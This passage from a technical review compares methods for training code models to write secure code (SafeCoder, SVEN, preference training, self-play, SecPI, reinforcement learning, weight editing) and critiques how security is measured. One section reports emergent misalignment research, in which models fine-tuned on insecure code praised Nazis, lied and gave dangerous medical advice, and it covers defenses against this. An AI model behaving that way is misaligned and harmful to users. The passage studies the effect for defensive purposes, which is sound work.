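The rest of the RSA program, about 40 tokens of imports, function header and return statement, is the same in both versions. Suppose the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9. Without a mask, they would add 40 × 0.105 = 4.2 to L_sec, while the key size, the one token that matters for security, would add 1.2, or 22% of the total loss.

The effect on L_vul is much worse. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an unlikelihood loss of 2.3, so the 40 harmless tokens would contribute 92 and the short key 0.92, or 1% of the total. Training would mainly penalise the model for writing `import` and `return`. L_sec would reward the same tokens, since the secure program also contains them. The sum −log P − log(1 − P) is smallest at P = 0.5, so the two losses together would push the probability of a token such as `import` towards 0.5.

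When He and colleagues trained models without masks, the models' code was less secure, but their ordinary coding didn't suffer the damage this arithmetic predicts. StarCoder-1B solved 20.1% of the HumanEval exercises on the first attempt without masks and 19.4% with them. The most likely explanation is that the much larger set of ordinary instruction data retrained the model to write `import` as fast as the security data trained it not to.

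Some fixes, such as the escaping fix, only add code. For these, a character-by-character comparison would mark nothing in the vulnerable program, so the model would learn nothing from it. In SVEN, He and Vechev therefore mark individual characters in the repaired program but whole lines in the vulnerable one, which worked better than using either kind of mask for both.

### One run on two datasets

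SafeCoder mixes the security pairs with an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset and goes through them in random order. The model trains with L_std on ordinary examples and with L_sec + L_vul on security examples. This method needs no weight to balance the two goals, and it avoids a phase of security-only training in which the model could forget its other abilities.

The ordinary data consisted of 33,000 coding exercises for the three coding models and 18,000 real conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic chatbots for the three general-purpose models. Jingxuan He and colleagues report that these sets were 12 and 5 times the size of the security data, which is correct only if duplicated security examples are counted. The model's weights are updated once every 16 examples, so each update uses on average one or two security examples for the coding models and two or three for the general-purpose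 ones. This was enough to make the models' code more secure, and it adds little to the training time.

The duplicates come from oversampling, in which He and colleagues copy rare examples until each combination of weakness type and language has at least k examples. To choose k, they trained StarCoder-1B five times at each of several values. Without oversampling, the security rate was lower and varied more from run to run. Setting k to 20 helped a good deal, and larger values added little. They chose 20 for the coding models and 40 for the general-purpose ones.

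Oversampling was not enough for weak keys in Java, which had only one training pair. The Java result was still 0%, even though k = 20 and two passes through the data mean the model trained on that pair about 40 times, unless it was in the tenth of the data set aside for validation. *Secure-Instruct*, the later synthetic-data method, starts from the claim that limited and imbalanced data make SafeCoder less effective and less general.

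### Which parts do the work

He et al. removed one component of SafeCoder at a time and retrained two of their models without it. The table gives the security rate and, in brackets, the share of HumanEval exercises solved on the first attempt.

| Version | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning only | 62.9% (20.4%) | 69.9% (48.3%) |
| SafeCoder without the newly mined pairs | 74.1% (19.2%) | 69.2% (44.6%) |
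| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% (20.1%) | 80.3% (47.1%) |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% (19.3%) | 79.0% (46.7%) |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% (19.4%) | 90.9% (46.1%) |

The newly mined data matters most. Without masks, both models still get about half or more of the full gain. The unlikelihood loss raises the security rate by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2. Each figure comes from a single version of the model, and security rates vary between training runs, so the 5 points could be partly luck, though the larger differences are harder to explain that way.

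The new pairs also made some results much worse, which the averages hide. On three of the 60 test scenarios, adding them cut StarCoder-1B's security rate from 100% to 5% for a database query in Go, from 93% to 3% for hashing a password in Python, and from 81% to 24% for an RSA key in Go. All three involve a weakness type and language that the mined data covers. He and colleagues don't discuss these cases. A team that adopts the method should check the results for each weakness separately, because an average of 92% can include a few weaknesses on which the model got much worse.

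The paper describes the result as "security-for-free". This is a slight overstatement, because all six models scored 1 to 3 points lower on HumanEval than they did after ordinary instruction tuning. But the drop is small relative to the security gain, if that gain is real.

### Mixing against a KL penalty

SVEN and SafeCoder protect a model's other abilities in different ways, and He and colleagues compared the two on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 with the same security data. They adapted SVEN for this. Their version starts from a model that has already been through ordinary instruction tuning, trains all of its weights rather than a prefix, and uses the loss

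$$L_{sec} + L_{vul} + w_{KL}\,(L_{KL}^{sec} + L_{KL}^{vul}),$$

with a KL penalty on the unchanged tokens of both programs. They tried eight values of w_KL, doubling it each time from 0.2 to 25.6.

On both models, settings that improved security tended to worsen HumanEval results, and no value of w_KL matched SafeCoder on both security and HumanEval. Although the KL penalty and the security losses apply to different tokens, the same weights produce all the tokens, so a change that makes an escaping function more likely in one place will also shift probabilities elsewhere. The penalty can limit that shift only by limiting the change. It also applies only to the text of the security pairs, whereas SafeCoder's ordinary data trains the model on thousands of unrelated tasks.

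The adapted version of SVEN replaces its contrastive loss with SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss and removes the prefixes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mixing in ordinary data works better than a KL penalty when all the weights are trained, but it doesn't show how SafeCoder compares with the original SVEN.

### Penalising vulnerable code and teaching it

Every security example in SafeCoder contains a vulnerable program, which may worry readers who have heard that training on insecure code can turn a model malicious. That concern comes from an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. Afterwards the models misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis,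 lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave bad answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20% comes from eight questions the researchers picked because they produced interesting answers. On the 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

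Betley's experiment trains the model to write insecure programs, whereas SafeCoder trains it to avoid them. On the RSA example, Betley's loss would be −log P(1024), which makes the short key more likely, while SafeCoder's loss is −log(1 − P(1024)), which makes it less likely. SafeCoder also trains the model to write secure code, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that in the original experiment, models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In this field, SVEN's vulnerable prefix is the most similar to Betley's models, since it learns to write vulnerable code. But the user can remove the prefix, and He and Vechev tested it only on coding.

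Later work suggests the effect is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code and compared the results. Only two were consistently more misaligned after the insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour also appeared late. In one run of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 and was still behaving normally on other subjects, so stopping early would have avoided the problem. Others have found emergent misalignment in much smaller models, though mostly with other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice. Why such narrow training has such broad effects is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

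Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried several ways to prevent the effect, and two of them closely resemble SVEN's and SafeCoder's safeguards. One is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the other is mixing in ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, on the Python data from Betley's experiment. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge classified as misaligned, on general questions and on coding requests like those in training.

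| Training | General questions | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Secure code | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Insecure code with KL penalty | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| Insecure code with ordinary data mixed in | 0.6% | 51.7% |

Both safeguards removed most of the broad misbehaviour. Mixing left what the model learned from its training data intact, but the KL penalty halved it, the same trade-off that He and colleagues found with SVEN. In a separate test, Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, and with the KL penalty it learned nothing. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so how much it limits learning probably depends on how far the new behaviour is from the old.

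The table also suggests a small risk in training on secure code alone, which raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.1% to 1.3% and the share of incoherent ones from about 1% to 11%. These figures come from a single run, and part of the incoherence may just come from the model learning to answer everything with Python. SafeCoder is less exposed to this risk because most of its training data is ordinary instructions.

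Mixing can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary conversations in various proportions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 25% were misaligned. With 20% insecure code the figure was 22%, and some effect remained even at 5%. Training the model on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards didn't remove the effect either.

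This could matter for SafeCoder if some of its "repaired" programs are still vulnerable, since the model would then be learning to write vulnerable code. There are probably too few of them to worry about. Security pairs make up between 8 and 17% of the training mix, so even if a fifth of the repairs were bad, they would be at most about 3% of the mix, and the loss would apply only to their changed tokens. He and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, and scores stayed within about 3 points of those after ordinary instruction tuning. That is mildly reassuring, but TruthfulQA doesn't test for this kind of misbehaviour, and none of these experiments measured how an unlikelihood loss on vulnerable code affects the rest of a model's behaviour. Anyone using SafeCoder on a large model could test for this with little effort, and the test should include some prompts that look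 like code.

### Where the method can be used

SafeCoder is a way of doing instruction tuning, so it suits a developer who is about to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The SafeCoder paper lists two cases the method doesn't cover: a model that only completes code and never goes through instruction tuning, and a finished chat model that turns out to write insecure code and needs a patch.

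The second gap matters more in practice, because many teams start from a chat model someone else has already tuned. They could mix the security pairs with their own instruction data, but they rarely have the data the original developer used, and training on a different set may undo some of the developer's work. The adapted version of SVEN can be applied to a finished model, but it has the trade-off between security and working code. He and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning. They left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, for future work.

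## Other ways to train: preferences, self-play, reasoning and weight editing

SafeCoder trains a model to make vulnerable lines from GitHub less likely, whether or not the model would ever have written them. Most later methods work on a finished chat model, which SafeCoder doesn't suit, and several have the model write code first and then train it on its own mistakes.

### Preference pairs

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same request and teaches it to favour one of them. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others published in 2023. For a request x, a secure program y⁺ and an insecure program y⁻, the loss is

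$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_{ref}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where P is the model in training, P_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a scaling constant. Each training step computes the probability of both programs under both models, then adjusts the weights so that the secure program gains on the insecure one.

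In the RSA key example, with β = 1 and the same invented probabilities, the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, because the two models are identical. If training raises the probability of 2048 from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers that of 1024 from 0.60 to 0.05, the loss drops to 0.03. But it also drops, to 0.12, if 2048 falls to 0.20 while 1024 falls to 0.05. The loss depends only on how the probability of 2048 changes relative to that of 1024, so the model can become less likely to write the secure version as long as the probability of the insecure one falls by a larger factor. In the second case, the remaining 0.75 goes to tokens that appear in neither program and may not make working code.

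*ProSec* (2024) adds a preference-training stage to fully post-trained code models. It generates coding tasks likely to trigger particular flaws in the target model's code, then turns the flaws and their fixes into training pairs. The dataset is seven times the size of SafeCoder's. The pairs match the model's own weaknesses better than mined commits do, but each model requires its own set.

The ProSec paper reports that this training doesn't make the models less useful, but *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did for CodeLlama-7B. On CyberSecEval, a set of security-related coding tasks, ProSec raised the model's security rate from 64.5% to 77.0% but lowered its score for doing what the task required from 36.3 to 13.9 out of 100. A language model assigned that score, so it is a rough measure.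 On CWEval, where unit tests check the code, the score also fell, from 42.5 to 27.4.

Results on ordinary exercises suggest part of the reason. CodeLlama solved 26% of them on one attempt both before and after ProSec training. With ten attempts, it solved 35% after training, down from 57%, so its attempts had probably become much more alike. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

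*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) trains the model in two stages. In the first, ordinary SFT teaches the model to write a short security analysis, which names the weakness type and describes the problem, and then the secure program. In the second, localized preference optimization teaches it to favour the secure program over the insecure one, using information about which parts of the code the preference concerns. The first stage directly raises the probability of the secure program, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

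DPO already ignores some of the irrelevant code. If two programs begin with the same text, those tokens have the same probabilities in both and cancel out of the loss. Text after the first difference doesn't cancel, even where the two programs match again, because each token now follows different code. A pair that differs in one early line can therefore still produce a lot of noise. The two-stage method requires a dataset with written analyses and two rounds of training. Wang and colleagues point out that the method's evaluation didn't check whether the programs written for the security tasks worked, so it could have the same problem as ProSec.

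### Self-play from a marked point

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, use a method called Tree-like Self-Play that starts from secure code only, so it needs no vulnerable programs. A language model marks the "risk nodes" in each secure program, the places where a less careful programmer could have introduced a weakness. In a C program that copies text with `strncpy`, which takes a length limit, the risk node comes just before the function name, because a careless programmer would write `strcpy` there, which has no limit and can overrun the buffer.

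For each risk node, training then works as follows:

1. The current model receives the request and the secure program up to the node, and writes its own continuation.
2. The original secure program becomes the preferred answer and the model's version the rejected one.
3. A DPO-style loss compares the two, with the model from the start of the round as the reference.
4. At the end of the round, the improved model replaces the old one and writes new continuations.

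The two programs are identical up to the risk node, so only the tokens from there onwards affect the loss. Those tokens include the rest of both programs as well as the security decision, so Chen and colleagues are only partly right to say that this puts all the training pressure on that decision.

The procedure also doesn't check whether the model's continuation is vulnerable. If the model writes a safe copy with a different variable name, training still treats it as the worse answer. So the method teaches the model partly to write securely and partly to write like its training data. As the model improves, more of its continuations will be safe, and Chen and colleagues concede that these examples become less challenging.

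For Python, they trained on SafeCoder's data and tested on 121 prompts, generating one program per prompt and checking it with CodeQL. The table gives their results for CodeLlama-7B. The last two columns show the share of HumanEval exercises solved within one and ten attempts.

| Training | Security rate | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| SFT on secure code | 57.0% | 34.1% | 54.8% |
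| Self-play without risk nodes | 69.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| SafeCoder | 73.7% | 33.9% | 52.5% |
| Tree-like Self-Play | 75.8% | 34.0% | 54.7% |

The most useful figure here is the 57.0%, which shows that imitating secure code barely helped. Every method that also penalised some alternative gained more than 14 points. Tree-like Self-Play beat SafeCoder by only 2.1 points, or two or three programs out of 121, so that lead may not mean much. Marking the risk nodes seems to help mainly by preserving the variety of the model's answers, which self-play on whole programs reduced. The prompts were not limited to weakness types in the training data, so none of these figures measures performance on those types alone.

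The result for C and C++ is harder to trust. A language model acting as judge counted 115 vulnerabilities in the base model's programs and 94 after training with Tree-like Self-Play. The paper reports the same two counts for a separate test in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, so the counts for at least one of the tests are probably wrong.

The training data for C and C++ also has problems. Its 1,353 repaired functions come from DiverseVul, one of the datasets with many wrong labels. In the paper's worked example, the request is for a function that securely decodes encrypted messages, but the reference answer is an OpenSSL function that signs receipts. Two security experts checked 15% of the annotations and mostly agreed with the language model (Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they checked where the risk nodes were, which doesn't help if the program doesn't match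 the request.

The results vary by weakness type in a way that fits the method's design. Cross-site scripting fell from 36 cases with self-play on whole programs to 16 with this method, and unchecked return values fell from 12 to none. But null-pointer errors rose from 7 to 14, and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, rose from 3 to 7. In the last two types, the mistake can come dozens of lines before the line where it does damage, so a single marked point captures little of the problem.

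The method requires annotating the data once and generating new continuations for every risk node in every round. Chen and colleagues used models of three and seven billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones.

### Teaching the model to look for weaknesses

SecPI, whose filtered programming exercises came up earlier, trains a model to reason about security before it writes. Wang and colleagues give a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, a programming problem I together with an instruction q. The instruction is to identify possible weaknesses, write working code, and then make sure the code contains none of them. The teacher produces a reasoning trace and a program, which together form a text z. The student then trains with the ordinary SFT loss, but without the instruction:

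$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, I).$$

Because q is missing, the student learns to do the security analysis unprompted. In one test, the task was to write a function that greets a user by name on a web page. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, put the name into the page unescaped, which allows cross-site scripting. When the prompt also requested secure code, the model removed spaces from the name, which does not prevent the attack. After SecPI training, it escaped the name without a reminder. For the C version, its reasoning started with buffer sizes, then returned to the task description and identified the weakness from the fact that the text would appear in a web page.

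On CWEval, training raised the share of QwQ's programs that were both secure and correct from 48.2% to 62.2%. Among the programs that worked, the share that were secure rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. The share that worked at all, calculated from these figures, fell from about 84% to 71%. QwQ also got worse at ordinary coding, dropping from 59.4% to 52.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

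Putting the instruction in the untrained QwQ's prompt gave it a secure-and-correct rate of 60.7%, only 1.5 points below the trained model, and left its LiveCodeBench score at 59.4%. Training makes a larger share of the working programs secure (87.5% against 77.6%), and it works even when the prompt omits the instruction. But a company that controls the system prompt could get most of the benefit without training.

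The training itself takes little compute. Three passes over 1,327 examples, with 48 examples per update, take about 83 updates, and the whole run used less than 32 GPU-hours.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the teacher model exactly which weakness each problem was likely to lead to. This worked best as a prompt for a model they had not fine-tuned, but it was much worse than their general instruction for producing training data. A teacher that has been told the task involves cross-site scripting doesn't need to look for it, so its reasoning starts from something like "the name must be escaped" and goes straight to the code.

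The student doesn't get the hint, so it has to produce that first conclusion from the problem alone, and the trace contains no steps leading to it. The student therefore learns to fix a weakness once someone has named it, but not to find the weakness, which is harder. The same objection may apply to the security analyses in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, since each begins with the number of the correct weakness type.

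Another experiment supports the idea that SecPI teaches a habit of checking. Wang and colleagues gave the teacher the same instruction but built a training set of the same size from problems their filter had classed as irrelevant to security. The share of working programs that were secure still rose by 26 points, compared with 30 for the security-relevant problems. Memorised fixes can't easily explain a gain that large. But the secure-and-correct rate rose by only 8 points instead of 14, so relevant problems do help. Training on competition-style puzzles lowered the secure-and-correct rate by 2 points, perhaps because the teacher had to invent risks.

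### Rewards for the model's own programs

Reinforcement learning needs no reference answer, because training makes the model's own higher-scoring programs more likely. *PurpCode* (2025) uses it to train a model that first analyses the user's intent and then the safety of the planned code. In one case study, the task involved `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as code. The much larger Qwen3-235B mentioned the risk but did nothing about it, while PurpCode-32B ran the code in a sandbox and accepted only a fixed list of trusted snippets.

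The PurpCode paper describes the model's performance on secure coding as "near perfect". On CWEval, however, Wang and colleagues measured a secure-and-correct rate of 30.9%, with 64.1% of the working programs secure. They give no score for the model PurpCode started from, so we can't tell from these figures how much the training helped. The training certainly took more resources than SecPI's, with reinforcement learning on 78,000 examples. Some of it was meant to teach the model to resist users who try to trick it into harmful behaviour.

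The main difficulty in reinforcement learning is scoring the generated code. Static analysers are slow, cover a limited list of weakness types and often need code that compiles. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a language model with eight billion parameters to do the scoring in their method, SecCoderX. They first trained it on 37,000 labelled programs with explanations by GPT-4.1, then rewarded it for each correct verdict on further labelled programs. During SecCoderX training, the scoring model receives both the code and the weakness type that the task is likely to trigger, so it only has to check for that type.

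The scoring model is unreliable. Averaged over four test sets, it caught 81% of vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, it would flag more than half of the safe programs in a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe ones. It still did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1, which suggests the task is hard.

SecCoderX also needs tasks for the model to attempt. Wu and colleagues took vulnerable snippets from existing datasets, had Gemini 2.5 Pro imagine software projects in which each might occur, and turned these into 24,000 requests covering 24 weakness types and five languages. For each request the model writes ten programs, and each program receives the reward

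$$r = r_{fmt} + r_{vul} + r_{len} + r_{vul}\, r_{len}\,(1 + r_{ast}).$$

Here r_fmt is 1 for correct formatting, and r_vul is 2 if the scoring model classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. The other two terms compare the program with what the model wrote before training. r_len is 1 if their lengths are similar and falls to −2 if they are very different, and r_ast measures how similar their structures are, from 0 to 1.

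A well-formatted, secure program of similar length, with a structural similarity of 0.8, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of similar length scores 2. An almost empty program contains no vulnerability but scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the model can't get a high score by writing almost no code.

The training algorithm, GRPO, takes each reward in a group of ten, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If three programs score 7.6 and seven score 2, the secure ones get about +1.5 and the vulnerable ones about −0.65. Training then makes the tokens of the secure programs more likely and those of the vulnerable ones less likely. If all ten are vulnerable, they all earn r_vul = 0 and the group provides no training signal about security. This kind of training can only strengthen secure habits that the model already shows occasionally.

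The reward uses similarity to the old program as a proxy for whether the new one works, rather than testing it directly. SVEN's KL penalty served the same purpose. The table gives the results for CodeLlama-7B. The "combined" columns weight each secure program by how well it does the task, so they give partial credit, unlike the secure-and-correct rate.

| Version | Secure, CyberSecEval | Combined, CyberSecEval | Secure, CWEval | Combined, CWEval |
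|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.5% | 21.0% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| ProSec | 77.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SafeCoder | 79.1% | 18.7% | 21.0% | 15.6% |
| SecCoderX | 73.6% | 25.8% | 24.4% | 18.1% |

SafeCoder and ProSec have the highest security rates on CyberSecEval, but SecCoderX has the best combined score for security and functionality, with functionality judged by a language model. On CWEval, which used unit tests instead, SecCoderX did slightly worse than the model before this training. Wu and colleagues report a 10% relative improvement, which for CodeLlama is a gain of two points on average.

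That gain is modest for the amount of computing involved. Training makes five passes through 24,000 requests and generates ten programs for each request per pass, or up to 1.2 million programs, and the scoring model has to write out its reasoning about every one. The design could probably be simpler, since removing the structural similarity term raised the combined score slightly, although functionality fell by 5.6 points.

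### Editing the weights directly

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that takes much less compute, which is to calculate a small change to a few of the model's weights. The study used 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from SVEN, covering nine weakness types. From each pair, it took up to 150 tokens of code before the first difference and used the next 50 tokens of the repaired version as the target.

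The simplest form of such an edit is easy to write down. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Moving the output in the direction −g makes the repair more likely. The change

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\frac{g h^{\top}}{h^{\top}h}$$

moves the output for h by exactly −ηg, where η sets the size of the step. For any other input h′ it moves the output by

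$$-\eta g\,\frac{h^{\top}h'}{h^{\top}h}.$$

If the fraction is zero, the edit has no effect on h′. If it is 0.3, h′ gets 30% of the push, even if that code is unrelated to security. This overlap lets a fix carry over to similar code, but it also damages unrelated code, and the damage can build up over 710 edits.

UltraEdit, the fastest editor in the study, uses a formula of this general kind on one layer near the end of the model. It took about 95 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and raised the security rate on the nine trained types from 67.7% to 73.5%. DINM, which searches for the most relevant neurons and adjusts them, reached 79.2%, but it cut the share of HumanEval exercises that the model solved from 38.1% to 24.0%. UltraEdit caused no such drop in Llama, though it cut DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score from 46.7% to 31.1%.

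To repair the damage, Sun and colleagues developed SafeEdit, which follows UltraEdit with ordinary instruction tuning on coding exercises. Its loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P(c_t \mid c_{<t}, i) + \mu\,\lVert\theta_{edit}-\theta^{e}_{edit}\rVert^2,$$

where i is an instruction and c the answer, θ_edit stands for the weights that UltraEdit changed, and θ^e_edit for their values just after the edit. The second term keeps those weights near their edited values while training adjusts the rest freely. The exercises come from Code Evol-Instruct, which SafeCoder also mixes into its training. SafeEdit therefore does in two steps roughly what SafeCoder does in one.

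SafeEdit also lacks the speed that made editing attractive. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 25,719 seconds (about seven hours) on one GPU, 270 times as long as UltraEdit. The model's HumanEval score rose to 45.7%, well above its starting score, but its security rate on the trained types was only 70.6%, against 68.6% for the original model under the same settings. With just 24 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 92%.

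The best evidence for SafeEdit comes from the 91 tasks that Fu and colleagues wrote to test security and function together. Across eight models, the average secure-and-correct rate rose from 44.3% to 50.3%, and every model improved. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the edits, because SafeEdit was not compared with a version that had the same instruction tuning but no edits. In tests by He and colleagues, ordinary instruction tuning alone raised security rates by 3 to 10 points, and SafeEdit raised the average security rate by 4.6 points. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest coder of the eight, SafeEdit lowered the HumanEval score from 82.7% to 74.1%, so it may reduce coding ability more in models that are already good at coding.

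### When each method is worth its cost

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice depends more on the model a team already has. For a reasoning model, the sensible first step is to try SecPI's instruction as a prompt and train only if that isn't enough. SafeCoder suits a pretrained model that still needs instruction tuning, because it adds little work to a training run that is needed anyway, and the alternatives have not yet beaten it by a convincing margin.

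| Method | What it adds to imitation | Main cost | Worth it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | Insecure programs marked as worse | A large set of pairs for each model | A finished chat model needs a patch, and tests confirm that its code still works |
| Localized preference optimization | A written analysis, and where the two programs differ | Annotated pairs and two training stages | Good pairs exist that differ in only a few lines |
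| Tree-like Self-Play | The model's own continuation from a risk node | Annotation, and new samples every round | The team has secure code but no vulnerable counterparts |
| SecPI | Reasoning that searches for weaknesses | Under $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model | A reasoning model must write secure code without a special prompt |
| PurpCode | Rewards for the model's own answers | Reinforcement learning on 78,000 examples | The model must also resist malicious users |
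| SecCoderX | Verdicts from a trained scoring model | Up to 1.2 million scored programs | The team can reuse the scoring model for several code models |
| UltraEdit | A calculated change to a few weights | One or two minutes | A few known weaknesses need a quick patch, with functional tests afterwards |
| SafeEdit | UltraEdit's change, plus ordinary coding data | About seven GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model | The model is weak at coding and needs instruction tuning anyway |

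## Measuring whether the code really became safer

Most studies in this field, including SafeCoder's, measure security in much the same way:

1. Researchers write a fixed set of scenarios, each an unfinished program that a careless programmer could easily finish with one particular weakness. SafeCoder's main test has 60.
2. The model completes each scenario many times. He and colleagues took 100 samples per scenario at a temperature of 0.4, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest tokens.
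3. They discard the programs that don't parse or compile.
4. CodeQL checks the rest for the weakness that the scenario targets, and only for that one.
5. The security rate is the share of these remaining programs in which CodeQL finds nothing.
6. A separate benchmark, such as HumanEval, measures whether the model can still write working code.

Nobody checks whether the programs in step 4 do what the scenario requires. Broken programs drop out at step 3, and a program that parses but does nothing will pass step 4. HumanEval doesn't reveal either problem, because its exercises are different and rarely involve security.

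### Two ways to score the same programs

In this invented example, a model writes 100 programs before security training and 100 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Do not parse | 5 | 20 |
| Pass CodeQL | 57 | 72 |
| Pass the functional tests | 40 | 30 |
| Pass both | 24 | 24 |
| Security rate | 57 of 95 (60%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 24 of 100 (24%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
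| Secure share of working programs | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The security rate rises by 30 points, about as much as in the SafeCoder paper, but the model doesn't write any more programs that both work and are secure. Of the 72 programs that pass CodeQL after training, 48 don't work.

Still, the training cut the number of working programs with a security hole from 16 to 6. This matters because a programmer will usually notice a broken program and throw it away, but may put a working, insecure one into a product. The secure-and-correct rate can therefore hide a real benefit, just as the security rate can hide a real drawback. The last row helps to separate the two. It gives the share of working programs that are secure (80%), which is multiplied by the share of programs that work (30%) to get the secure-and-correct rate. That row can also mislead, because if a model fails more often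 on the riskiest tasks, its working programs will look safer as a group.

Fu and colleagues introduced both of these measures, under the names secure-pass@1 and secure@1_pass. The more general secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is secure and correct. If c of n samples pass both checks, the usual estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 24 good programs in 100, this gives 24% for k = 1 and 94% for k = 10. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten programs is good, so k = 1 is the better guide to ordinary use.

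The problem also occurs in practice with SVEN, which lowered CodeGen-2.7B's score by only about 2 points on HumanEval but by 7 points on the security tasks that Fu and colleagues wrote.

The older scenarios had to be rewritten before they could be tested. One required the program to "unsubscribe" an email address from a MySQL database without explaining what that meant. The new version has an instruction to delete the address and uses SQLite, which keeps a database in an ordinary file. The test can then create a small database, run the program and check whether the address is gone.

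In the same experiments, changing the sampling procedure helped more than SVEN's training did. Beam sampling, which tracks several partial programs instead of committing to one token at a time, raised the untuned CodeGen's secure-and-correct rate from about 26% to 34%. SVEN's training added 3 points under ordinary sampling. Comparing tuned and untuned models with different sampling settings is therefore nearly worthless for measuring the effect of training.

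### How often the analysers are wrong

The largest comparison of this kind so far is *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026). It covers SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. CodeGuard+, a constrained decoding method from Fu and colleagues, steers the choice of tokens towards code that meets stated security rules. PromSec repeatedly scans the generated code and rewrites the prompt.

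The tasks are all in Python and come from two benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with tests. SecCodePLT has 1,201 security-related tasks, and Dai and colleagues had a language model write tests for them based on the reference solutions. They checked each program with CodeQL and two other static analysers, Bearer and Bandit.

Different analysers gave very different security rates for the same model. On BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder had a security rate of 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. GPT-4o with no security training scored almost the same (99.0%, 74.8% and 64.0%). CodeQL rated nearly every model close to 100% on these tasks, so its scores had almost no room to rise.

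To find out which tool was right, Dai and colleagues reviewed by hand a random sample of 44 programs generated by Mistral-7B with SVEN. Their published counts add up to only 42, half of which were vulnerable. The table also includes two language models they tried as judges. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, of 21 | Safe programs flagged, of 21 | Share of a real gain that would show |
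|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 14% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 0% |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs, so it would have given this set a security rate of 95%, when the true rate was 50%. Using all three analysers together helps, but they would still miss at least 7 vulnerable programs even if no two caught the same one. The language models make the opposite error and flag secure programs as vulnerable. Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts were no help in telling secure programs from vulnerable ones.

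The last column follows from simple algebra. Suppose a checker catches a share d of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If training raises the true security rate by Δ, the measured rate rises by

$$(d-f)\,\Delta.$$

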